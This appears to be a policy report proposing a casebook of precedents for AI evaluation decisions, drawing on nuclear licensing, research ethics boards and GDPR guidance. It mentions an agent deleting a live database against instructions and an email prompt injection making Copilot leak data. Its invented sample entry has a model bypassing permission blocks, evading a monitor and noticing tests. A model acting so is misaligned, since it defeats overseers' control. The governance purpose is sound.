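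The manager then graded the similarity as high if staff could apply the precedent directly, medium if they had to make limited technical changes, and low if they had to make major changes or had found no precedent. This grade and the difficulty of the request determined how many hours the manager should allow for the evaluation.

| Similarity to the precedent | Hours for a simple, low-risk request | Hours for a request of medium difficulty or risk | Hours for a difficult or high-risk request |
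|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 40 | 72 |
| Medium | 40 | 72 | 96 |
| Low, or no precedent | 72 | 96 | Set in a separate plan |

A very similar precedent therefore cut the estimate by 72% for a simple request and by 58% for one of medium difficulty. Even with such a precedent, staff expected to spend 72 hours on the hardest requests, as long as on a simple request without any precedent. The agency based these figures on past reviews, but they were planning estimates and do not show whether the shorter reviews were as good.

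The section on precedent in the current LIC-101 (Appendix B, section 4.2) contains cautions instead of search instructions. Operators often say in their applications whether a request is based on a precedent, although no regulation requires them to. An operator has little reason to cite a decision that went against a similar plant, so staff can't assume that its list of precedents is complete.

The agency is also trying out AI for this work. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* (Nakanishi) describes a tool that NRC staff built to help review requests to run a plant at higher power. Each review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 technical branches. The tool's functions include comparing an application with precedents and with questions that reviewers asked operators in the past. Staff choose which documents it can use, and a person remains responsible for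 the judgement. Staff are also asking which of the old questions are still necessary. This is sensible, because a tool that searches old files could easily lead reviewers to repeat questions that no longer matter.

### What reviewers check before they rely on it

Under section 4.2, staff who want to reuse an evaluation should:

- make sure it is appropriate for the new request;
- check that it meets current expectations for format, findings, guidance and technical content;
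- use the version that the agency issued, not a draft;
- replace the facts about the earlier plant with facts about the new one;
- get the agreement of the relevant technical branch, unless formal guidance provides another route.

The warning about drafts matters because managers and lawyers may change the text before the agency issues it, and a reviewer who copies a draft may bring back a mistake they had corrected. The warning about plant details suggests that reviewers reuse whole passages, so they could easily attribute one plant's equipment to another. An AI developer that starts a new system card from the last one could likewise attribute the old model's test settings and safeguards to the new model.

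The staff don't have to follow precedents, but if they depart from one, particularly one the operator cited, they should explain why in the evaluation so that the decision doesn't look arbitrary or inconsistent. They must also check whether a change of position is a "backfit" or a "forward fit". A backfit is, roughly, a new requirement for an already licensed plant. A forward fit is a new requirement that the agency attaches to an approval the operator has requested. Each has its own procedure, including rules for notifying the operator.

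These procedures protect operators who have spent money relying on the agency's earlier position. They also make it more work for staff to tighten a lenient position than to leave it alone. This would be wrong for AI models, because a developer should find it easier to withdraw a clearance than a finding of danger.

The NRC's guidance to staff on using precedents has become slightly more cautious. In the 2012 revision, the list began by telling staff to use precedents, where applicable, "to achieve efficiency and consistency". The current version for power reactors, which took effect in August 2020, says only that precedents can help with this, and the warnings follow immediately. It was due for recertification in August 2025. According to the NRC, an executive order of May 2025 directed it to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance, so the instruction may well change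 again.

### Approvals that staff expect to reuse

Some NRC approvals are meant for reuse. In a "topical report", a company describes a method that many operators will want to use, and NRC staff evaluate it once. The approval comes with limitations and conditions. When an operator later relies on the report, the reviewer checks whether the operator has stayed within them. If it hasn't, the reviewer must identify the condition in the new evaluation, assess the departure and explain why it is or isn't acceptable. This is a better basis for reuse than an ordinary precedent, because the people who approved the method knew that others would rely on the approval and wrote down its limits.

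A decision is a poor precedent if its main reason can stop being true without anyone noticing. LIC-101 tells staff not to base any part of an approval on an operator's voluntary commitment, because such a commitment isn't legally binding. Staff can rely on it only after it becomes a legal requirement or the operator adds it to a document whose changes the agency controls. A decision to release an AI model has the same weakness if it depends on a customer's promise to monitor the model. The developer could address this by putting the promise in the contract.

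In 1986 the agency also published short examples, to guide its staff, of changes that were likely or unlikely to involve a significant hazard. The distinction affects whether the public can ask for a hearing before the change takes effect. Power increases were on the "likely" list. Staff papers from 2001 and 2006 drew on experience with many requests for power increases, and LIC-101 now advises that project managers will probably be able to propose a finding of no significant hazard for them. Someone who reads only the 1986 list will expect the opposite. A published example needs a note beside it when practice changes, even if every later document is correct.

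### The 2001 audit

In June 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Indian Point 2 plant in New York postpone an inspection of its steam generator tubes. One of the tubes failed in February 2000. Representative Sue Kelly questioned the review behind the approval, and the agency's inspector general began an audit of how staff handled such requests, which then numbered about 1,500 a year.

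The auditors found no concerns about the technical quality of safety evaluations. Nobody they interviewed, inside or outside the agency, could name a plant where a flawed evaluation had led to a problem. The agency's lawyers said it had never lost a legal challenge to an amendment. This is fairly weak evidence, because the auditors collected opinions of the evaluations without redoing the engineering, and many of the people they asked worked for the agency.

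The auditors chose four requests, including the one from Indian Point, and asked for documents showing that staff had completed each step of the technical review. Staff produced adequate documents for seven of 38 steps, incomplete ones for 16 and none for the other 15. The missing documents may have existed, since the auditors counted only what staff could readily find.

The use of precedent was among the worst-documented parts. Staff could not show in any of the four cases that the technical branches had identified the applicable precedents and compared the request with them. The planning forms for one plant, South Texas, listed possible precedents. None of the files recorded a grade for how similar a precedent was, although that grade was supposed to help set the hours. Managers replied that staff settled these matters in conversation and that the final evaluation would name any precedent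 they had used.

Under that practice, if an evaluation names no precedent, a reader can't tell whether staff searched and found nothing or never searched. The NRC Office of the Inspector General suggested attaching a list of the sources searched and the results to the planning form, so that the technical branches could add or remove items. An AI developer could do this in two lines, and the entry would be most useful when the search found nothing.

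The audit also recommended clearer rules on which documents to keep. Six months later, the agency added a section to LIC-101 that specified which licensing documents belonged in its official records.

### Research boards that give no reasons

At American hospitals and universities, committees called institutional review boards decide whether researchers may carry out studies on people. A board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the knowledge to be gained. Developers make a similar judgement when they decide whether to accept a model's residual risk.

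Coleman (2003), in *Rationalizing Risk Assessment in Human Subject Research*, compares research ethics boards to juries, which announce a result without explaining it. Under the federal rules he describes, a board has to record its reasons when it rejects a study or asks for changes, or when members discuss a disputed issue. It can otherwise approve a study without giving reasons. Coleman finds this ironic, because only an approved study can injure anyone. A lack of dispute may also mean only that nobody read the plan carefully.

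The sociologist Laura Stark found that research ethics boards rely on local precedents, meaning their own earlier decisions. This probably makes each board's decisions more consistent with one another, but two boards that started with different views won't converge, because neither sees the other's cases.

The American Association of University Professors' *IRB Final Report* mentions biomedical researchers' charge that the system of institutional review boards (IRBs) produces "inconsistent results from one IRB to the next". In *"Minimal risk" poses ethical issues to IRB, investigators*, the bioethicist John Lantos imagines one board deciding that a questionnaire carries more than minimal risk while another decides that it doesn't. He says the decisions are "sealed and confidential", so nobody can find out why they differ.

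Complaints don't show how often boards disagree, but even rare disagreement causes trouble in a large study. If 20 hospitals take part and each board has an independent 10% chance of demanding a change the others consider unnecessary, there is an 88% chance that at least one board will do so. The researchers must then either run slightly different studies in different places or persuade every board to accept the change.

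### The proposals for published decisions

Jay Katz, a physician who taught at Yale Law School, had earlier proposed publishing decisions about research on people so that other boards could follow them. Coleman described in more detail how such a system might work. Boards would write opinions and compare each new study with earlier ones, including those reviewed by other boards. Members would ask whether a procedure is more or less risky than procedures that other boards had already classified, rather than whether it is a "minimal risk" in the abstract.

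A higher body would hear appeals, and its decisions would bind the boards below it. Decisions by boards of equal rank would only be persuasive, because otherwise the first board to face a question would decide it for everyone. A board could depart from its own earlier decisions but would have to explain why. Coleman considered making a board's decisions binding on itself, which might encourage more care, but thought this could lock the board into a mistake.

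Coleman also noticed that usually only researchers care enough to appeal, and only when a board has turned them down. A collection of cases built from appeals would therefore include many decisions that were arguably too strict and none that were too lax. He wanted some approvals to go to the higher body as well, for example when a set number of board members had voted against the study or when it exposed vulnerable people to more than minimal risk with no benefit to them. A casebook for AI evaluations would have the same problem if it included only decisions that a product team had challenged.

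He also wanted boards to share what happened after they approved a study. In an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers took patients with schizophrenia off their medication and gave them placebos, to learn what predicts a relapse. One patient killed himself, and another hitchhiked to Washington to try to assassinate the president. Some boards later allowed such studies only if the patients stayed in hospital. Those boards had learned of the danger through publicity, and they might never have heard about a less dramatic failure.

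The legal scholar Larry Alexander objects to reasoning from earlier cases because, if the first decisions were wrong, later ones will repeat the error. Coleman replies that comparing cases can also expose a mistake, as long as nobody has to follow the earlier decision. Critics also worry that people notice superficial similarities first, so two lawsuits may seem alike because both involve car accidents. Written reasons help a little, because a reader can check whether the shared feature mattered.

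The hardest objection is that boards usually weigh everything about a study together rather than apply a precise rule, so it is difficult to turn their decision into a principle for the next case. Coleman accepts this but thinks earlier decisions can still show how much weight to give a particular concern, such as the privacy of medical records. That seems right, though it means such cases will narrow disagreements more often than they settle them.

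### Why published precedent did not take hold

Coleman's account suggests several reasons. Boards did not have to write down why they approved studies, so there was little to publish. The system's designers had deliberately left decisions to local committees because they thought these would know participants' attitudes. Coleman thought this made sense for questions such as how to explain a study to recent immigrants, but not for judging whether a skin drug is likely to cause a painful rash.

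The boards were also overworked and short of money. There were an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 of them in 1998. If 4,000 boards had each written up 50 decisions a year, the collection would have grown by 200,000 cases annually. Someone would have had to select the few worth reading, and no institution was responsible for doing so.

For large studies, an easier way to make decisions consistent was to have one panel judge the main issues for every hospital. By 2003 the National Cancer Institute was using a national panel this way in its big trials, while local boards dealt with local matters. With one panel, hospitals can't disagree about the main issues, and nobody has to publish anything. But the panel's reasoning helps with the next study only if someone writes it down. A company with a single safety committee is in a similar position, because its decisions may look consistent for as long as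 the same people serve on it.

### Invented cases about data breaches

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that loses control of personal data must normally tell its national regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Staff often have to judge the risk quickly, with incomplete facts.

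The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, wrote *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2022) to help them. The guidelines contain 18 scenarios, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. The scenarios are fictitious, but the firm considered them representative of what it saw in practice.

National Law Review's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Examples Regarding Data Breach Notification* (2021) reports that the draft guidelines took account of the breaches regulators had dealt with since the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. EFDPO's *EDPB adopts Guidelines on examples regarding data breach notification* (2021) describes them as an inventory of the cases that national regulators considered most common. The guidelines group these cases by type, including ransomware attacks, theft of data, and lost or stolen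 devices and papers, and give typical good and bad practices for each type.

Unlike a collection of common cases, the European device authorities' manual covers products that are hard to classify. Common cases are better for training people who must act within three days, but they help less with a breach that regulators have never seen.

Writers of fictitious cases can also change one fact at a time, which is rarely possible with real ones. In this invented example, a thief steals a clinic's laptop containing patient records:

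| What changes | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the records are strongly encrypted, the thief has no key, and the clinic has a full backup | The clinic records the theft but notifies nobody |
| The records are not encrypted | High risk: the clinic tells the regulator and the patients |
| The records are encrypted, but there is no backup | The clinic tells the regulator, and also the patients if the loss could seriously harm their treatment |

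The second row shows that encryption determines whether a stranger can read the data. The third row, where nobody has read anything, is more instructive because many people think of a breach only as a leak. If the clinic had lacked both encryption and a backup in a single case, a reader couldn't tell which had changed the result. The device manual's entries on treated textiles and examination table covers have this problem, because the two products differ in several ways.

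A developer could vary an evaluation decision in the same way. It could describe a model, a test score and a set of safeguards, then change only the model's access to tools and say whether the decision would be different.

Coleman points out in his discussion of research boards that a hypothetical case contains only what its author thought of, while real cases raise complications that nobody would have imagined. For example, few people would have invented the software flag that switched off Anthropic's filters for its contractors. A fictitious case also has no real outcome, so later events can't show that its author was wrong. The EDPB reduced the first problem by basing its cases on real experience, but readers can't look up the originals.

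The regulators have corrected the guidelines once. They adopted version 1.0 on 14 January 2021 and asked for comments, and version 2.0 followed on 14 December 2021. The page for the first version, the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Data Breach Notification* (2021), lists responses from insurers, drug companies, data protection officers and private individuals, among others. In June 2026 the EDPB showed no later version. The basic cases may not need one, since a stolen laptop raises much the same questions as it did in 2021, but the ransomware cases will probably become outdated sooner because methods of attack change.

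### The three approaches compared

None of the three fields treats ordinary past decisions as binding. The fields differ more in how much of the reasoning outsiders can see and in who is responsible for correcting it.

| | Nuclear licensing | Research ethics | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the cases** | NRC staff, when they decide real requests | Each board for itself, often without reasons for approvals | National regulators together, as fictitious cases |
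| **Whether they bind** | No, but staff should explain why they don't follow one | No; Coleman would make only appeal decisions binding | No; the GDPR binds, and the cases show how regulators read it |
| **How they are corrected** | Staff change their position in a later evaluation, after checking whether this places a new demand on a plant | A board can decide differently next time, and other boards may never know | The EDPB issues a new version; it has done so once, after public consultation |
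| **Evidence of their effect** | Planning estimates fell from 72 hours to 20 for simple requests with a close precedent; the 2001 interviews raised no concerns about quality, but the files rarely showed how staff had used precedents | Arguments and single examples, such as the schizophrenia study; complaints that boards are inconsistent | A law firm's opinion that the guidance is "(somewhat) helpful" |

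## Starting and maintaining a casebook for AI evaluations

A casebook for AI evaluations could build on existing work. Researchers have tested whether past cases help people and language models judge new ones. Others have published templates for safety arguments and a registry of failures by AI agents, and the European Commission is drafting a list of worked examples for the AI Act.

### An experiment with past cases

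In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) compared written rules with earlier decisions as ways of guiding a judgement. In one task, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments. In the other, 60 people who had seen toxic content online rated how toxic social media posts were on a scale from 1 to 5. They came from two groups, only one of which had been a target of such content.

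In the rules version, participants decided after reading the community's guidelines or the standard rating instructions. In the cases version, they saw the 15 past cases whose wording was closest to the new one and marked each as a precedent or as not applicable. The researchers then worked out the decision from the outcomes of the precedents. Language models also did both versions. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the group's recorded judgement. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate decisions were with cases than with rules.

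| Group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Saw toxic content, not a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Saw toxic content and was a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

In the last community, people ask whether somebody behaved badly in a quarrel. Its moderators are lenient in ambiguous cases, and Chen and Zhang suspect this leniency left less for precedents to clear up.

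The gains are large, but the samples are small. Testing five groups also makes a chance finding more likely, so a common correction would require a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05. Three of the language model results meet that threshold, but none of the results for people clearly does.

Participants in the case version also gave their own final answer, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had marked. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free answers were not significantly more accurate than answers based on rules, but in the AmItheAsshole community they were 20 points more accurate. So reading similar cases mostly helped less than having to follow them.

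These results may not carry over to catastrophic risk. A Reddit community decides what the right answer about a comment is, so a method succeeds if it matches the community's past judgements. Whether a model can help someone build a weapon doesn't depend on what an earlier panel believed, and a method that reproduces old judgements will reproduce the mistakes in them. Developers also make few release decisions and may not notice a bad one for years, whereas moderators have a huge stock of decided comments and soon hear about a bad removal. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two cases are alike, since two test reports can be almost identical except that one model had tools.

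It is still worth copying the part of the method that requires a developer to say whether each of the closest earlier cases applies and why, but without letting a majority of those cases decide the new one.

### Templates, incidents and examples

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a library of reusable parts for safety cases, with three types of claim, five of argument and seven of evidence. Templates show how to combine these parts, and four patterns cover recurring problems, such as a model that changes after approval or a system with no agreed right answers to test it against. For the second problem, the developer argues that the system is no worse than what people use now. American device makers argue in much the same way. The weakness of this argument is that the baseline may be mediocre.

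A casebook could use the shared vocabulary. Lee and colleagues point out that two teams may mean different things by a "robustness claim", which makes their safety cases hard to compare. They also propose a registry where agencies could store and share verified safety cases. Their one case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so we can't tell from it whether the templates suit the hardest decisions, such as those about weapons or cyberattacks. The templates also give only the structure of an argument, so a casebook would still need decided cases to show which arguments people accepted.

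*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 failures disclosed since 2022 that involve AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools. Its rules are stricter than those of most registries. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a source they could retrieve and an exact quotation from it. They listed another 52 leads without this support separately and excluded them from all statistics. Every record has a permanent number that will not be reused.

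The registry separates harm that happened from harm that somebody showed to be possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but nobody documented a victim. A casebook needs the same distinction in its records of what happened after a decision.

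Kumar and colleagues also used the registry to check InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents. An attacker triggers the failure in all 1,054 of the benchmark's cases, but the registry has 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. A developer that relied on InjecAgent alone would have no evidence about such failures.

The number of records depends on who publishes, so it doesn't show how often agents fail. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm. Without the ten most frequent sources, the share is 40%. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so nobody knows how often two people labeling separately would have agreed. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the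 data in September 2026.

The closest thing to an official list of AI cases covers which uses make a system "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on such systems. This is a different question from the ones an evaluation casebook would cover, because the category depends on what a system is for and not on a capability test. According to the law firm Arendt, the Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with a comprehensive list of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the Commission missed that date. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of the year as the target for the final text, which was still outstanding in early December.

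The delay matters less because the EU has also postponed the rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

In the examples, a system that directly protects the physical integrity of critical infrastructure is high-risk, but one meant only for cybersecurity isn't, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company also can't escape the category by excluding a use in its terms of service while promoting it in its marketing. European device authorities reached a similar conclusion about the root canal solutions.

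The examples are not binding, and the Commission may update them. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, still expect them to influence regulators, much as a court may be persuaded by a neighbouring court's decision without being bound by it. The AI Office plans to keep collecting new cases from companies, national authorities and others. But the guidelines cover only classification, so they won't help decide whether a model's test results are good enough.

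### Choosing the cases

The first entries can come from decisions that are already public, since nobody needs a company's permission to write about them. OpenAI's choice to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct answers would make a good entry, as would Anthropic's finding on automated research, together with METR's disagreement with it.

After that, developers would have to submit cases, and the editors would have to reject most of them. If five developers each release four models a year and make 150 evaluation decisions per model, they make 3,000 decisions a year, and a casebook that adds 30 entries a year would include 1% of them. Editors should look for decisions that competent people could have disagreed about and that others will soon face. They should accept a case only if someone outside the company has seen the evidence. Until then, it can go on a holding list like the one Kumar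 and colleagues keep.

Developers shouldn't choose which of their decisions go into the casebook. Each developer could give the editors a list of all its decisions, with one line per decision, and the editors could draw a third of the year's entries at random from those lists. Any decision that an outside evaluator disputed, or that the developer later corrected, should go in automatically. The casebook should also include decisions to hold a model back.

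### Writing, voting and removing names

The person who made the decision shouldn't write the entry. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities that the Code asks companies to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A casebook can divide its work in a similar way. The owner of the decision supplies the record and checks the facts, an editor who works for the casebook writes the entry, and a third person looks for faults in it.

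*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes a similar loop for safety cases. A writer sends the case to a red team, which either returns it with criticism or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also send it back. A red team reviewing a casebook entry would mainly look for a missing fact that would change how readers apply the entry.

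Objectors should write their own dissent, as in the original record, or at least approve its wording. Editors can replace names with roles but should keep the details that give an objection its weight. If a job title would identify someone, editors can instead write "a person who had read the test logs". The editors keep the names in a sealed file.

A panel of nine members from evaluation groups, government, universities and developers could then vote on whether the entry is accurate and its reasoning good enough for others to reuse. Nobody would vote on a case from their own organisation. An entry would need six votes in favour, however many members took part, so a member's silence could not help it pass, unlike under the Helsinki procedure. If an entry failed, the editors would publish it as disputed, with both views.

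### Index and expiry

Readers will usually come with a new model and a particular worry, so the index should have main headings for the harm, the test and the threshold. A developer with a strong result on ExploitBench could look up cyberattacks, then that test, then the level it was meant to detect. The editors need a fixed list of terms for each heading and should write "unknown" where evidence is missing, so that readers don't mistake a blank for reassurance. Each entry should also state what was decided.

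Every entry needs an expiry date, counted from when the tests were run, not from publication. Twelve months is a reasonable limit for a clearance. A finding of danger could last three years, since it usually still applies to stronger models. Some events should end an entry early, such as the discovery of a much better elicitation method, models scoring close to the maximum on the test, or an attack that gets past the safeguard. Expired entries should stay online, but developers could no longer rely on them without new evidence.

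### A sample entry

Model K and everything in its entry are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Number and status** | 2026-017, version 1.0, settled |
| **Index** | Harm: unauthorised action by a model. Test: blocked-permission tasks. Threshold: 1% of runs. Outcome: partly refused |
| **Question** | May Model K change the developer's live code overnight without a person approving each change? |
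| **Setting** | Used by the developer's own engineers. A monitor reads the model's actions and can stop a task |
| **Options** | Allow it with the monitor; allow it only in a copy of the code; forbid overnight work |
| **Evidence** | 400 simulated tasks in which the model lacked a permission it needed. It got round the block in two (0.5%; 95% interval 0.1% to 1.8%), and the monitor stopped one of them. An outside evaluator read all the logs |
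| **Decision** | Copy only. A person approves each change before it reaches the live code |
| **Reasons** | The developer had decided before the test that the upper end of the interval must be below 1%. The monitor missed one action of two, so it couldn't make up for the result. Mistakes in a copy can be undone |
| **Remark, not a reason** | The model saves each engineer about an hour a day |
| **Dissent** | "Neither action did any damage, and our own staff take such shortcuts." From an engineer who had the logs for four days. The decision-maker replied that the simulation contained nothing to damage |
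| **Uncertainty** | The model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 6% of runs, so it may behave worse at work |
| **Covers** | Any model whose interval on this test extends above 1%, if the developer wants the same access for it |
| **Does not cover** | Models that can act outside the company's systems; deliberate misuse by staff |
| **What would change the result** | No more than two such actions in 800 new tasks, which would bring the upper end down to 0.9% |
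| **Vote** | Seven in favour, one against, one excluded. The member against thought the tasks too artificial to justify even the copy |
| **Later events** | No incident by November 2026; next check March 2027 |
| **Dates** | Decided September 2026; adopted November 2026; expires September 2027, or when the monitor changes |

Suppose another developer's model gets around a block once in 400 tasks. The upper end of its interval is about 1.4%, so the entry applies even though the model did better than Model K. With no such actions in 400 tasks, the upper end would be 0.9% and the entry wouldn't apply. A developer that had set its own limit at 2% could reject the 1% figure, but it would have to explain why and still address the point about the monitor.

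### What could go wrong

Removing company names will not hide much, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a date and a test score will often identify the company. It's better to admit this and promise anonymity only to individuals. Companies already publish much of this material in system cards, so for many entries the extra exposure is small. For the rest, the editors can delay publication or leave out the exact score.

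The casebook will also have few cases in its first years, so many searches will find nothing. A developer that finds nothing at least learns that it's deciding something new and should record its reasons with more care.

The speed of AI progress is a more serious difficulty. If the panel worked at the average pace of the European device authorities, a clearance valid for 12 months would reach readers less than three weeks before it expired. The panel therefore needs a deadline of about eight weeks, and should publish an entry as disputed if it can't agree by then. Entries about method will also last longer than entries about particular models, because questions such as how to count refusals, or what to do when a test's answers leak, will still matter after everyone has stopped using the model that first prompted them.

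Competition law limits what rivals may do together. Companies that agreed to delay their products, or told each other about future releases, could face serious legal trouble in Europe or the United States. Having an independent editor describe finished decisions is much less risky, particularly if each company remains free to ignore the entry. A lawyer should still read the drafts. The editor can put dangerous or commercially sensitive details in a sealed annex and mark the omission like any other redaction.

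A weak early decision could become the norm, because Chen and Zhang's method treats past judgements as reliable and a few bad ones would keep leading to more. Overruling is one remedy, but somebody first has to notice the mistake. Each year the editors could give the facts of a few old cases, without the outcomes, to people who had never seen them. If most of these newcomers decided a case differently, the panel would reopen the entry. If half of them worked without the casebook, the editors could also learn whether using it makes decisions more alike.

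Developers will want to cite only the cases that help them, as nuclear operators can when they ask for a licence change. A developer that cites one entry should therefore have to list every current entry filed under the same harm and test, and write a line on why each does or doesn't apply. For 15 entries at ten minutes each, that takes two and a half hours. Anyone reviewing the decision can repeat the search and see what the developer left out.

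### Who could run it

An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum would find it easiest to get cases, because its members know the tests in detail and may speak more freely to each other than to a regulator. But they would be choosing and judging their own decisions. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) makes a similar criticism of Facebook's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's content moderation. It argues that the board's authority comes from the company's priorities and not from the people its rulings affect, however careful its procedures are. This criticism applies less to a casebook that binds nobody, but it would become stronger if courts or regulators began to treat the entries as the standard of reasonable care.

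A government institute has a better claim to act for the public, can protect classified material, and may have legal power to back its requests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments after recent incidents. Their answers could supply good cases. Uuk also describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding European duties rest on companies' own declarations and asking the EU to build the capacity to check them. A casebook would have the same weakness if the officials running it couldn't check its facts. Companies may also hold back if the people who collect their cases can fine them. An institute without enforcement powers, such as UK AISI, would probably learn more from them, though its priorities could still change with the government.

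Independent evaluators could start a casebook soonest. They already publish disagreements with developers and know how a test can mislead. But they are few, they depend on companies for access, and they would sometimes be writing about disputes they took part in. A single question can also take them months, as METR's study of Anthropic's research did.

It would make sense for evaluators to write the first dozen entries from public documents, with someone else handling any case that involves their own work. If developers and reviewers found those entries useful, a government institute could take over the sealed files and appoint the panel. The industry body could get its members to use the same form for internal records and to hand over their lists of decisions. Editing thirty entries a year, at five working days each, would take 150 days, about two-thirds of a full-time job. The panel's time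 would cost more, but access to the evidence will probably be harder to get than the money.
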